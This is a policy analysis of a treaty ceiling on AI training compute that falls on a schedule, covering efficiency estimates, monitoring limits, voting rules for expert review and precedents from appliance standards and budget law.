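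Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give another reason progress might slow. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested saved less than a factor of ten in total, and others described in the literature added less than another factor of ten. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could therefore account for less than a hundredfold of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's 2024 study found between 2012 and 2023. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is a factor of about 1.5 a year.

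Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gain to a few changes that save more compute in larger training runs. According to Epoch AI's account of their results, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older type of network at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. On this view, much of what looks like algorithmic progress happened because developers kept training larger models, with training compute growing about fourfold a year. A ceiling would end that growth, and each cut would move developers to a smaller scale, where the same methods save less. A schedule based on estimates from the largest models would therefore fall too fast.

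Relying on this would be risky. Their experiments went no higher than about 10^18 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of a 10^22 run, and they had to extrapolate from there. Their explanation also barely covers better data. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year with little growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than larger runs do. The safest basis for d would be measurements from models trained close to the ceiling.

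Efficiency could also start to improve faster if AI systems take over more of the research. Tadepalli modelled this and found that progress kept accelerating, with no extra compute or researchers, in 49 percent of his simulations. This happened in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. He did not model limits on training compute, which might prevent this acceleration. If they did not, no constant value of d could keep up with the efficiency gains.

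### The lower limit

Inspectors can't enforce a ceiling that falls too low. MIRI's draft requires monitoring for clusters larger than 16 H100 chips, but MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't monitor clusters that small reliably. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI thinks inspectors might notice a run that long.

Each cut shortens the time the same 16 chips need to exceed the ceiling. If the ceiling falls to a third of its previous level each year, that time would be about 243 days after the first cut, 81 after the second, 27 after the third and 9 after the fourth. With a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP, it would be about a week. Real runs take longer, but the time falls at the same rate. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so one of 10^22 might cost about ten thousand, which many companies and university departments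 could afford.

The schedule also affects the treaty's other thresholds. Once the ceiling reached 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's reporting requirement begins, every legal run would be exempt from reporting. If the reporting threshold fell along with the ceiling, it would by then be 10^20 FLOP, which a single A100 chip can compute in under four days. MIRI chose 10^22 partly to keep hobbyists from breaking the rules by accident. MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training would need a schedule too. With a threefold yearly cut, the main ceiling would drop below that limit after about two years, and developers could then use more compute to improve an old model than to train a new one.

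Faster efficiency gains require a steeper schedule and shorten its useful life. As the table shows, the schedule remains useful for 4.2 years if efficiency triples every year and 1.1 years if it improves sixtyfold every year. Starting at 10^26 FLOP would double these times, but it would also allow initial runs a hundred times larger.

A slower decline would give inspectors more time in which legal runs are large enough to watch properly, but it would allow more capable models until the ceiling reached its lower limit. If efficiency triples every year and the ceiling only halves, the ceiling takes 6.6 years to reach 10^22, and the effective ceiling is by then about 15 times its starting level. A ceiling that fell threefold a year and stopped at 10^22 would reach that limit more than two years sooner, but the effective ceiling on the later date would be the same, because the legal limit and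 the state of algorithms would be the same.

Once the ceiling reaches its lower limit, the schedule can stop, and the effective ceiling then rises again at the full rate of algorithmic progress. The schedule can also keep lowering the ceiling, which would still restrict developers who obey the law or use monitored data centres, but not those who use hidden clusters. Sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year whatever the treaty allows, and better algorithms make that amount of compute more dangerous every year.

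The schedule is better used at this point as a deadline, because negotiators can estimate years ahead when the ceiling will reach 10^22 and write into the treaty what must be in place by then. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring starts, although the second would make inspections more intrusive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours limits on data flow in and out of a group of chips. With a slow enough connection, the chips could still be used to answer users' questions but could not efficiently join other groups to train a large model. Barnett expects that governing AI through compute would no longer be feasible if algorithms improved until a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

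### Yearly steps and runs already under way

With one cut a year, the effective ceiling follows a sawtooth. If efficiency triples each year and the ceiling falls threefold each January, the effective ceiling climbs from 10^24 to almost 3 × 10^24 by the end of December and then drops back. Drafters who want it never to exceed 10^24 would have to make each cut a year in advance. They could also cut monthly by just under 9 percent, which compounds to the same yearly decline and keeps the effective ceiling from rising more than about 10 percent above its starting level.

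This assumes that progress is smooth. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that efficiency usually improves in jumps, so even a ceiling that fell every day would match progress only on average. Frequent cuts also leave developers little to gain by rushing to start a run before the next cut, but reviewers can't examine twelve cuts a year as carefully as one. A reasonable compromise would be to lower the ceiling monthly and review the rate once a year.

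The treaty has to specify which ceiling applies to a run already under way when the ceiling falls. Suppose a developer starts a 90-day run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP on 1 December, under a ceiling of 10^24, and the ceiling drops to 3.3 × 10^23 on 1 January. If the new ceiling applied at once, the developer would have to stop around 3 January, with about a third of the training done. Unlike a power plant, which can burn less fuel when its cap falls, the developer may be left with a model worth very little.

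Applying the ceiling in force on the day the run began is fairer and reduces safety only slightly, because a developer who keeps using the methods from that day produces a model no more capable than the old ceiling allowed at the time. However, developers could start many runs shortly before a cut, pause them and resume later with better algorithms. To prevent this, the treaty could require developers to register the planned compute, the training method and an end date before they start. A run that changed its method or missed its end date would then come under the new ceiling.

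### Calendar dates and measured triggers

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests tying each cut to measured gains in efficiency instead of fixed dates, so negotiators would not have to predict those gains. A bad forecast left the EU's emissions cap too high for years. Its first fixed schedule assumed higher emissions than occurred after the 2008 financial crisis, and by 2013 emitters held around two billion spare allowances. The EU began to correct this automatically only in 2019, with a reserve that withholds allowances from auction when more than 833 million are in circulation and releases some when there are fewer than 400 million. If a compute treaty took six years to correct a schedule under which the effective ceiling doubled every year, the ceiling would by then be 64 times too high.

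However, a measured trigger needs a reliable measurement. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their capability scale could detect a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. With moderate noise, it did so within two or three months. But it also gave false alarms, on average in 38 percent of simulations in which progress had not sped up. When they applied the same method to real models, they found that progress had accelerated 1.95-fold from about April 2024. This was just short of their twofold threshold, so it would not have triggered a treaty rule that used the same threshold.

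Some of these problems would shrink under a treaty. Epoch AI attributes much of the uncertainty about efficiency to poor data, including missing figures for training compute, which inspectors would have for every run they monitored. Most of the largest models would also have used similar amounts of compute, which would make efficiency gains easier to see. But developers would know that a good result could lower the ceiling, and those who wanted to keep it high could withhold their best methods from the tests.

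A strong reason to lower the ceiling on fixed dates by default is that developers can't delay a date by hiding their progress. Measurements of that progress can still prompt an early review, where a false alarm takes up some of the reviewers' time. If the same alarm cut the ceiling automatically, developers might have to cancel training runs unnecessarily.

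## The one-way review: what reviewers may decide, and by what majority

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ so widely that any schedule will probably lower the ceiling too fast or too slowly. The reviewers' job is to correct the schedule. The treaty must specify what evidence justifies each correction, how many votes it needs, when it takes effect and whether it expires automatically.

The table gives one workable set of rules for a fifteen-member body and monthly cuts that lower the ceiling to a third of its level each year. The numbers are illustrative.

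| Decision | Evidence | Votes | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten, up to a year ahead of schedule | Faster progress, or a dangerous model near the ceiling | 8 | After 30 days, or at once if there is danger | After a year, unless 8 members confirm it |
| Tighten further | The same, but more serious | 10 | The same | The same, but 10 members must confirm it |
| Short hold | Missing or disputed data | 8 | At the next cut | After three months, when the missed cuts apply together |
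| Long hold | Slower progress than expected | 10 | At the next cut | After a year |
| Loosen | Proof that larger runs are safe | 10 | After six months | After a year, unless 10 members renew it |

Each required majority is a share of the whole membership. If loosening instead required two thirds of those present, and ten members made a quorum, seven votes could be enough. An absent member should therefore count as a vote against loosening.

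### Tightening

If records of monitored runs show that developers need less compute for a given capability than the schedule assumes, the lower ceiling can take effect after thirty days and exempt registered runs, which use older methods. If testers find dangerous abilities in a model trained just below the current ceiling, the lower ceiling should apply at once, even to runs under way, because those runs may produce the same abilities.

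If the power to tighten were unlimited, eight members could lower the ceiling almost to zero, and undoing that would take ten votes. It is safer to limit how far ahead of schedule the ceiling may fall. With a limit of one year, eight votes could never push it below a third of the scheduled level. Limiting the size of each cut instead would not help much, since the same eight could vote again a month later.

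Drafters also have to decide how a tightening affects later cuts. Suppose the schedule sets the ceiling at 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP in January and eight members lower it to 2 × 10^23. If their vote only brings cuts forward, the ceiling stays at 2 × 10^23 until the schedule falls below that level in July, then follows the schedule to 1.1 × 10^23 the following January. If their vote lowers the whole schedule, the ceiling reaches 6.7 × 10^22 that same January.

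Bringing cuts forward is the better default, because reviewers can easily mistake noise in the data for faster progress. It also prevents the ceiling from jumping when a cut lapses, since a cut that was at most a year ahead of schedule has no effect left after a year. By contrast, when the thirty-day emergency orders in the 2025 treaty drafts lapse, the ceiling returns to its previous level. If the reviewers still believe after a year that the gain was real, they can confirm the cut, which moves the whole schedule down.

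Eight members could lower the ceiling at most threefold, which would sometimes be too little. After another 7.2-fold efficiency gain like the transformer's, a threefold cut would leave the effective ceiling 2.4 times too high. A deeper cut would require two more members to agree.

### Whether a hold counts as loosening

A hold weakens the limit even though it leaves the legal number unchanged. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, skipping a year's cuts weakens the limit as much as tripling the ceiling would if algorithms didn't improve.

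If eight votes were enough for a hold of any length, eight members who could never raise the ceiling could still hold it in place every November. After three years, the effective ceiling would be 27 times its original level, the same as if there were no schedule. The schedule would still take effect whenever the body could not find eight votes to stop it, but it would barely constrain a settled majority.

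If every hold takes ten votes, any six members can keep the ceiling falling. This protects the schedule even when it rests on a bad forecast, since nine members who saw that the ceiling was falling too fast could not stop it. Ten votes also seems like a lot for a delay of a few weeks while a laboratory repeats a disputed test.

The table therefore sets different rules for short and long holds. Eight members can delay the cuts by three months, perhaps once every two years. If progress is threefold a year, this raises the effective ceiling by at most 32 percent. When the hold ends, the missed cuts take effect together and the ceiling returns to the original schedule. Without this catch-up, each short hold would permanently delay every later cut, and a majority could gradually stretch the schedule through repeated holds. Any longer or additional hold counts as loosening.

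Long holds are still a clumsy way to correct a wrong rate. If efficiency doubled each year, the body would have to suspend the cuts for about four and a half months of every year to keep the effective ceiling level. Changing the yearly decline from threefold to twofold would have the same effect with one decision. Because that change slows the ceiling's fall, it should also require ten votes.

### Loosening

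Reviewers who want to raise the ceiling should have to show that larger models are harmless or that developers can control them. Slow progress in algorithms justifies lowering the ceiling more slowly, but it doesn't show whether a more capable model would be safe. The evidence should come from independent tests of models trained at the current ceiling, and a second team should repeat the tests. Six months' notice would give inspectors time to prepare for larger runs.

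Expiry does less to correct a mistaken increase than a mistaken cut. When an increase lapses, the models trained under it still exist, and others may have copied them. The return to the schedule would also be abrupt. If members raised the ceiling to 2 × 10^24 FLOP in January, it would drop eighteenfold the next January, to 1.1 × 10^23, and developers would rush to start runs before that date. The drop would be much smaller if members had only slowed the decline for that year.

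### US appliance standards

The closest working example of one-way expert revision is the US Department of Energy's process for setting minimum efficiency standards for household appliances. Since 1987, section 6295(o)(1) of Title 42 of the US Code has barred the Secretary of Energy from issuing an amended standard that increases a product's permitted energy use or decreases its required efficiency. A 2007 law requires the department to review each standard every six years. The Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026) explains that a review can end only in a stricter standard or no change.

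Appliance standards do not tighten by default. If the department misses a review, the old standard stays in force. By 2021 the department was late with 33 rulemakings, equal to about half of its standards, and it says that revising one typically takes at least three years. The bar prevented weaker standards but could not make the department issue stricter ones on time. A compute ceiling with a one-way review but no scheduled decline would probably have the same problem.

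The main test of the bar began in January 2001, when the department published a new standard for central air conditioners. It raised the required seasonal efficiency rating from about 10 to 13 and gave manufacturers five years to comply. Eleven days later, the department postponed the rule's effective date, and in April it suspended the rule indefinitely. In 2002 it lowered the new requirement from 13 to 12. It also issued a definition under which the bar would not apply until the effective date had passed or the department had finished reconsidering the standard, whichever came later.

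Ten states sued, along with environmental and consumer groups, and the Second Circuit struck down the weaker standard in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004). The judges ruled that the bar applied from the day of publication, and that changing an effective date could amount to amending or rescinding the standard. They also rejected the department's definition, because it would have let the department escape the bar forever by postponing or reconsidering each new standard, and so control a rule that Congress wrote to limit it.

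Another federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2009), enforced a similar clause, ruling that the Environmental Protection Agency had violated a provision against backsliding when it revised its ozone rules. Courts also hear complaints that a standard is too strict. *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances* (Farah, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a panel of three judges ordered the Department of Energy to reconsider its 2024 rule for ovens, stoves and cooktops.

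In May 2025 the Department of Energy announced 24 actions to relax or remove efficiency and water standards. It argued that the legal bar on weakening standards protects only the levels Congress wrote into the statute and doesn't apply to products the statute doesn't name. Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) rejects this reading as contrary to the statute's text. A group of Democratic-led states is ready to sue if the department completes the rollbacks, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump administration moves to gut energy efficiency rules for home appliances*.

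As of late summer 2026, the department had completed none of the 17 rescissions of product standards it proposed in 2025, according to an advocate of the standards in The Western Journal's *Biden's DOE Set Invasive Rules Over Your Stove, Furnace, and Washer*. In November, *DOE Energy Efficiency Rollbacks Portend Clashes With States* (Lev, Hodges and Neal, 2026) still described the department as considering cutbacks. The bar may explain the delay, but the department is also slow to tighten standards, and no court has yet ruled on its new arguments.

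Opponents of the standards have had more success in other ways. Two of the 24 actions became final, according to the Congressional Research Service. One repealed the definition of a showerhead, and the other withdrew a decision to bring certain gas products under the programme. Congress, which the bar does not bind, revoked three recently tightened standards in 2025. In February 2026 the House passed a bill that would let the department revoke standards, but the Senate had not acted on it by late August.

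The department also wants to make tightening harder. A rule it proposed in July 2026 would require it to follow fixed procedural steps before making a standard stricter but leave it more freedom when it deregulates, according to National Law Review's *DOE Proposes Significant Changes to Energy Conservation Standards Rulemaking Process*. A new standard would generally have to cut energy use by at least 10 percent or save a large fixed amount of energy. The Congressional Research Service calculated that a different threshold, which the department adopted in 2020 but never applied, would have stopped 14 of the 26 rulemakings from 2013 to 2017. A compute treaty should also protect the ordinary majority for tightening, since members could otherwise block tightening by demanding more studies.

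### Loosening by other means

A treaty body could avoid a ten-vote requirement for loosening the ceiling by granting carve-outs. If it granted one for medical models of up to 10^25 FLOP, for example, a developer could use it to train a general model by including medical papers in the training data. Carve-outs should therefore need the same ten votes as loosening, and each should have an expiry date and its own compute limit. They should also specify the training data, which inspectors can check more easily than a developer's intentions.

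Changing how inspectors count FLOP is a less conspicuous way to loosen the ceiling. If the body decided that an 8-bit operation counted as half an operation, developers who train at that precision could do twice as much computation under the same ceiling. This would cancel seven and a half months of scheduled cuts. Excluding the compute used for post-training or for generating training data would have a similar effect. The body needs to update its definitions as chips and training methods change, but the treaty could require runs to stay below the ceiling under both the old and new counting methods unless ten members vote to retire the old one.

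The treaty should also say that cuts take effect whether or not a review has happened. Otherwise members could postpone the review and claim that the cut had to wait for it. Delays in publication can also hold up a decision. In 2016 the Energy Department signed four appliance standards but did not publish them. They took legal effect only after a court ordered the department to issue them, which it did in January 2020. The period before a tighter ceiling takes effect should therefore begin with the vote, without a further step by the secretariat. To keep a chair from blocking a vote, the treaty could let any five members call a review.

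A general rule would catch ways of loosening the ceiling that the drafters did not foresee. The treaty could classify a decision as loosening if it makes legal any training run that the schedule would have forbidden. The short hold would be the only exception. An ordinary majority of reviewers should not decide whether a decision is loosening, for the reason the Second Circuit gave in 2004. The treaty could leave that question to a separate legal panel and suspend the decision until the panel rules. Letting any six members classify a decision as loosening would be simpler, but it would give them a veto over harmless technical changes.

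This rule would not cover weak enforcement. In May 2026 the Energy Department kept its new commercial water heater standards but announced that it would not seek civil penalties under them for equipment made before October 2027, a year after the standards were due to start. Inspectors under a compute treaty could likewise ignore runs slightly above the ceiling. Drafters could require inspectors to report every excess to all member states, which would at least make the leniency visible.

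The American bar is stricter than the hybrid's, because the department may not weaken a standard however strong the evidence. A bill that Senator Mike Lee introduced in August 2026 would let it do so on "clear and convincing evidence", though the permitted reasons include keeping out foreign competitors. Officials have more reason to look for indirect ways to correct a standard that is too strict when they have no legal way to do it. This is an argument for letting a supermajority loosen the compute ceiling openly.

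### States have no such court above them

US courts can enforce the bar because the department is subject to them and private groups can sue it. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction, and it cannot force a powerful state to comply. A developer or campaign group that objected to an illegal increase in the ceiling could not normally bring a case there.

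Even a strong court might act too late. The Second Circuit ruled three years after the department first postponed the air-conditioner standard, which was early enough because manufacturers had until 2006 to comply. An illegal three-year delay in lowering a compute ceiling could let developers train far more capable models, and a later ruling could not undo that. A treaty would need an interim rule that keeps the scheduled ceiling in force during a dispute.

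American manufacturers also have some reason to defend the standards. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *Zero Based Regulating NOPR Comments* argues that the bar on weakening them lets firms invest in efficient products without hedging against a rollback. When the department proposed weaker standards in 2025, trade groups objected that manufacturers had already made these investments. AI developers would have less to lose from a higher ceiling, although those that specialised in small models might oppose one.

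National courts could help enforce the ceiling if each country wrote it into its own law and allowed increases only after a ten-vote decision. Similarly, New York, Vermont, Colorado and Hawaii have laws that keep federal appliance standards in place if the federal government removes them, according to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *States Can Avert Utility Bill Hikes Federal Efficiency Standards Rollbacks* (2026). But federal law would still override these state laws if the federal government removed only the latest standard and left a weaker one in force. A compute treaty could avoid this gap by always allowing stricter national limits. However, national laws would give other countries little assurance where judges cannot rule against the government.

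States might insist on voting on changes themselves and let the experts only propose them. If states had to approve each tightening, they would gain a second chance to block it, and lowering the ceiling could become as hard as raising it. The review could stay one-way if a tightening by the experts stood unless two thirds of the states rejected it within sixty days, while a loosening needed the approval of two thirds of the experts and two thirds of the states.

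Letting a majority of reviewers tighten a ceiling for every state would be unusual in international law. Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, examined 491 procedures for amending environmental agreements and found that most give every member a veto. Where a majority can adopt an amendment, states that disagree can often opt out. Members of the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on toxic chemicals, added 20 substances to its original list of 12. China accepted 11 of the additions, India eight and Australia none. If states could opt out of a tighter compute ceiling, developers could move their largest training runs to the states that opted out.

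States might accept a binding majority vote more readily if they knew its limits in advance. Eight votes could bring the ceiling forward by at most one year, so a government could calculate before ratifying how low an ordinary majority could set it on any date. That calculation would not cover confirmed cuts that move the schedule itself, but the treaty could cap those too, for example at a total of two years over its life.

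## What happens when reviewers cannot agree

Whatever majorities a treaty requires, sometimes no proposal will get enough votes. The reversion point then determines the ceiling. It also affects what passes, because members compare each proposal with what they would get if it failed.

Romer and Rosenthal worked out this effect for public spending in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, an official such as a school superintendent wants the largest possible budget and is the only person who may propose one. Voters approve or reject the proposal by majority. If they reject it, spending goes to a level the law fixes in advance.

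A deciding voter who wants to spend $100 per resident, and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount, will approve anything up to $110 if rejection means spending $90. If rejection means closing the schools and spending nothing, she will approve up to $200. The worse the default is for her, the more she will concede to avoid it. Voters can therefore be better off when the law lets the official spend a moderate amount without their approval, because rejecting a proposal then does them less harm. In another of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, the old bridge is so bad that voters approve a replacement more expensive than any of them wants.

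Their model covers a single vote in which the official knows exactly what each voter wants. A sequel, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979), covers uncertain turnout and repeated elections.

Oregon school districts had a default budget that changed by formula, much like a scheduled compute ceiling. Without a vote, each district could spend an amount that was based on its 1916 spending and rose 6 percent a year. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a low 1916 figure would spend more, because a rejected budget would hurt them most. If they were right, spending levels from 1916 still affected budget votes sixty years later. Negotiators who set a compute ceiling's starting level and rate of decline may likewise decide who has the stronger position in votes long afterwards.

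### Two years without a decision

Suppose the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP and the reviewers fail to agree on anything for two years. The table gives the effective ceiling at the end, with and without a schedule that divides the ceiling by three each year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Fixed ceiling | Declining ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Twofold | 4 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^23 |
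| Threefold | 9 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Sixfold | 3.6 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 |

If efficiency triples each year, a fixed ceiling is in effect nine times looser after two years, while a ceiling that falls by two-thirds a year is as strict as it was at the start. If efficiency has stopped improving, the fixed ceiling is still right and the declining one is nine times too tight. Measured as a ratio, the declining ceiling stays closer than the fixed one to its original effective level whenever efficiency improves more than about 1.7-fold a year, and most published estimates are above that.

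Deadlock also changes what members will accept afterwards. If the ceiling stays fixed for two years while progress is threefold a year, members who want the original protection have to persuade others to cut the ceiling to a ninth, and they may settle for much less. If the ceiling declines and there is no progress, members who want larger training runs have to persuade others to raise it, and they may also settle for much less.

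### Five blocs and their preferred ceilings

Suppose five blocs of states, with one vote each, want different effective ceilings. In powers of ten, bloc A wants 22.5, B wants 23, C wants 23.5, D wants 24 and E wants 24.5. Each step of 0.5 is a factor of about 3.2, or roughly one year of progress at threefold per year. Tightening the ceiling takes three votes, and loosening it takes four.

If the effective ceiling is above 23.5, A, B and C want it lower and can tighten it. If it is below 23, B, C, D and E want it higher and can loosen it. Between 23 and 23.5, only A and B want to tighten it and only C, D and E want to loosen it, so no change passes.

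Now suppose the effective ceiling starts at 23.5 and the schedule lowers it faster than algorithmic progress raises it. C, D and E object, but they have only three of the four votes needed for a hold. Bloc B joins them once the effective ceiling reaches 23, and the four can then stop the fall at the level chosen by the second most cautious bloc. If three votes were enough for a hold, C, D and E would stop the fall at 23.5.

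A fixed ceiling that members can change only by consensus instead rises in effect as training becomes more efficient. E refuses every cut until the effective ceiling reaches 24.5, which takes about two years with threefold progress.

| Rule | Where the effective ceiling settles | Whose choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, schedule faster than progress | 23 | B |
| The same schedule, but three votes can hold | 23.5 | C |
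| Hybrid, schedule slower than progress | 23.5 | C |
| Fixed ceiling, three votes to change it | 23.5 | C |
| Fixed ceiling, consensus to change it | 24.5 | E |

With the same opinions, the five blocs can thus end up with effective ceilings that differ by a factor of 32. Under a consensus rule, the ceiling drifts up to the level the most permissive member wants, so a new member can raise that level but never lower it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives each council member a veto and foresees adding states with significant power over AI development. If its restrictions on research failed, each new member could raise the level the ceiling drifts to.

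The example assumes that the blocs have fixed preferences, care only about the effective ceiling, do not trade votes on other matters, and agree on what the effective ceiling currently is. If B thought efficiency had tripled while C thought it had not changed, their estimates of the current ceiling would differ by as much as their preferred ceilings do.

The table also assumes that members can make small changes at any time. If the ceiling instead falls once a year, a skilled proposer can do better than the table suggests. Suppose progress has stopped, the effective ceiling is 23, and the next cut will lower it to about 22.5. Bloc E controls the agenda and proposes a single alternative, just under 23.5. Bloc B slightly prefers this to the cut, so it votes in favour along with C, D and E. The steep schedule has led to a looser ceiling than B wanted. Romer and Rosenthal made a similar point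 about a plan in Congress to reset agencies' budgets to zero every five years. They argued that an agency could use the threat of losing a programme everyone needed to get a larger budget for it.

Letting every bloc make proposals would not protect B, because C, D and E would outvote it in a choice between 23 and 23.5. Smaller cuts would protect B better. If the ceiling fell monthly and members could vote on each cut, the next cut would lower the effective ceiling only to about 22.96, so B would reject anything above 23.04.

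A cautious proposer can exploit a fixed ceiling in the same way. In the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty, the technical staff control ordinary proposals. With these five blocs, they could wait until the effective ceiling had drifted to 24.5 and then propose one just above 22.5. Bloc C would vote for the proposal even though it wants a ceiling almost ten times higher. Open proposals would prevent this in this case, because C could propose 23.5 and no other proposal would beat it in a majority vote.

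### When members look ahead

So far the blocs have considered only the next decision. But if a decision stays in force until members agree to replace it, it also becomes the default for the next vote, and careful members will take that into account.

Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, give public spending as an example. In a recession, conservatives and liberals may both want to spend more. But conservatives may refuse, because they expect liberals to block a return to lower spending when the economy recovers. Liberals may refuse cuts in a boom because they expect conservatives to block a return to higher spending when the economy weakens.

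In Dziuda and Loeper's basic model, two players repeatedly choose between two policies, and the current policy stays unless both want to change it. In one calculation, both players favour the same policy on average, one strongly and the other barely. Their actual preferences differ 34 percent of the time, but they vote differently 77 percent of the time, because each is protecting the default it wants for later votes. This also makes future disagreement more likely, which gives them more reason to protect the default. In the published version (2016), Dziuda and Loeper find that even players with very similar preferences can reach complete gridlock if they care enough about the future.

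A rule meant to favour one policy can end up favouring the other. Dziuda and Loeper describe three voters who choose between two policies, L and R. When any change takes two votes, L is in force 69 percent of the time. In a second version, two votes can still adopt R, but removing it takes all three. L's share would then fall to 55 percent if the voters considered only the present, but it rises to 99.96 percent when they look ahead. The middle voter, who usually prefers L, hardly ever agrees to R even when R would be better for the moment, because it might be impossible to remove later.

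A one-way review has the same structure, with a tighter ceiling in place of R. Suppose testers find a worrying ability and bloc C would accept an effective ceiling of 23 for a year. Going back to 23.5 would take four votes, including B's, and B is content with 23. Bloc C may therefore vote against a cut that it thinks is justified now. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2018) finds more generally that strategic voting works against any bias in the rules. It also finds that members become more polarised as the required consensus grows and as conditions become more volatile, and AI policy is likely to be volatile.

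The jump to 99.96 percent comes from a numerical example with only two policies, and Dziuda and Loeper do not estimate how large the effect is in real institutions. Still, the effect is a good reason to make most decisions temporary, because in their model voters go back to voting on the merits when today's decision cannot change tomorrow's default. They recommend sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it.

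A scheduled ceiling can provide such a default. If a tightening only brings cuts forward and lapses after a year, C can vote for it without worrying about how to undo it. Bloc B can also allow a hold more easily if the ceiling returns to its schedule afterwards. C would still worry about undoing votes that move the whole schedule, so it might support a temporary cut and then refuse to confirm it.

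A default that does not depend on votes is useful only if it suits the conditions. Dziuda and Loeper prove that some externally fixed default will do at least as well as the ordinary rule, provided it can vary with conditions such as booms and recessions. A single default for all conditions may do worse if those conditions last a long time. If algorithmic progress slowed for a decade, members would do better to change the rate once than to correct the ceiling every year, even though they would then dispute the rate as a lasting decision.

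### Whether a painful default forces agreement

Negotiators sometimes choose a default that everyone dislikes, hoping it will make both sides compromise. The US Congress tried this in 2011 with the Budget Control Act, which created a "supercommittee" of six Democrats and six Republicans to find at least $1.5 trillion in budget savings over ten years. If Congress enacted less than $1.2 trillion in savings, automatic cuts would make up the difference, split between national security and domestic programmes so that both parties would lose something they valued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011*, the cuts were presumably meant to encourage a deal.

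The members met dozens of times in private. Republicans offered $300 billion in new tax revenue, and Democrats offered to cut hundreds of billions from health programmes. Neither offer satisfied the other side, and on 21 November 2011 the committee announced that it had failed. Thurber (2012), in *Agony, Angst, and the Failure of the Supercommittee*, mainly blames the ideological gap between the parties, but also weak leadership, interest groups and a divided public.

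Thurber also criticises the threat itself. Congress had delayed the automatic cuts for more than a year, until after the 2012 elections. Within a month of starting work, members were discussing how to undo them, especially the cuts to defence. The law had also exempted some of the largest programmes, including Medicaid and food stamps. A member who expected to escape the cuts had little reason to accept a painful compromise to prevent them.

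UN sanctions on Iran were a more believable threat. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme, lifted earlier sanctions but included a "snapback" procedure. Any participant in the agreement could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to keep its commitments. Thirty days later the old sanctions would return, unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted.

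France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025 that sanctions on Iran would return. They offered to delay the sanctions by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September, perhaps because of this threat, Iran agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency on a procedure for resuming inspections. The three governments did not consider this enough, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

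A painful default can lead two sides to compromise only if both expect it to take effect and there is a deal they both prefer to it. The supercommittee seems to have met neither condition. In the Iranian case, the threat was real, but the two sides could not find terms that both preferred to the sanctions.

These cases are weak evidence against a scheduled ceiling, because it does not have to frighten anyone into agreeing. If the ceiling falls as fast as algorithms improve, the effective ceiling stays level during a deadlock, which most members may accept. A deliberately steep schedule would be much riskier. It could leave the ceiling far too low if members failed to agree, and it would give more power to whoever controlled the proposals for loosening it.

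### How many votes it takes to cancel a default

From 1997 to 2015, Medicare, the US health programme for older people, had a formula called the Sustainable Growth Rate for setting doctors' fees. When spending exceeded a target, the formula lowered later fees to recover the excess. Congress let a 4.8 percent cut take effect in 2002. It then passed 17 laws between 2003 and April 2014 to override later cuts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015). Some of these laws lasted only a month.

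Congress could cancel a cut to doctors' Medicare fees by passing an ordinary law. *SGR Repealed In Historic Bipartisan Agreement* (2015) recounts that the American Medical Association and other medical groups had made repealing the formula behind the cuts a priority for more than a decade. A two-thirds voting rule might not have saved the formula. In 2013 a House committee approved a repeal bill by 51 votes to none, and a Senate committee passed another unanimously. Such a rule protects a default against a narrow majority, but not when almost everyone thinks the default is too harsh.

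Repeated overrides also made the formula harder to follow. The law at first limited fee cuts to 7 percent a year, but from 2006 each override provided that, when it expired, fees would be set as if it had never existed. Officials estimated cuts of 27.4 percent for January 2012 and 26.5 percent for January 2013, and Congress prevented both. A 21 percent cut was due on 1 April 2015. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015 (MACRA; P.L. 114-10)* (2015), President Obama signed the formula's repeal on 16 April.

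The drop could be even larger for a compute ceiling. If members suspended a threefold yearly decline for two years and the missed cuts then all took effect on one day, the ceiling would fall by 89 percent. Members who had avoided smaller cuts would probably avoid that one too. Catching up all at once is therefore sensible after a hold of a few months, but after a longer hold the ceiling should return to its schedule gradually.

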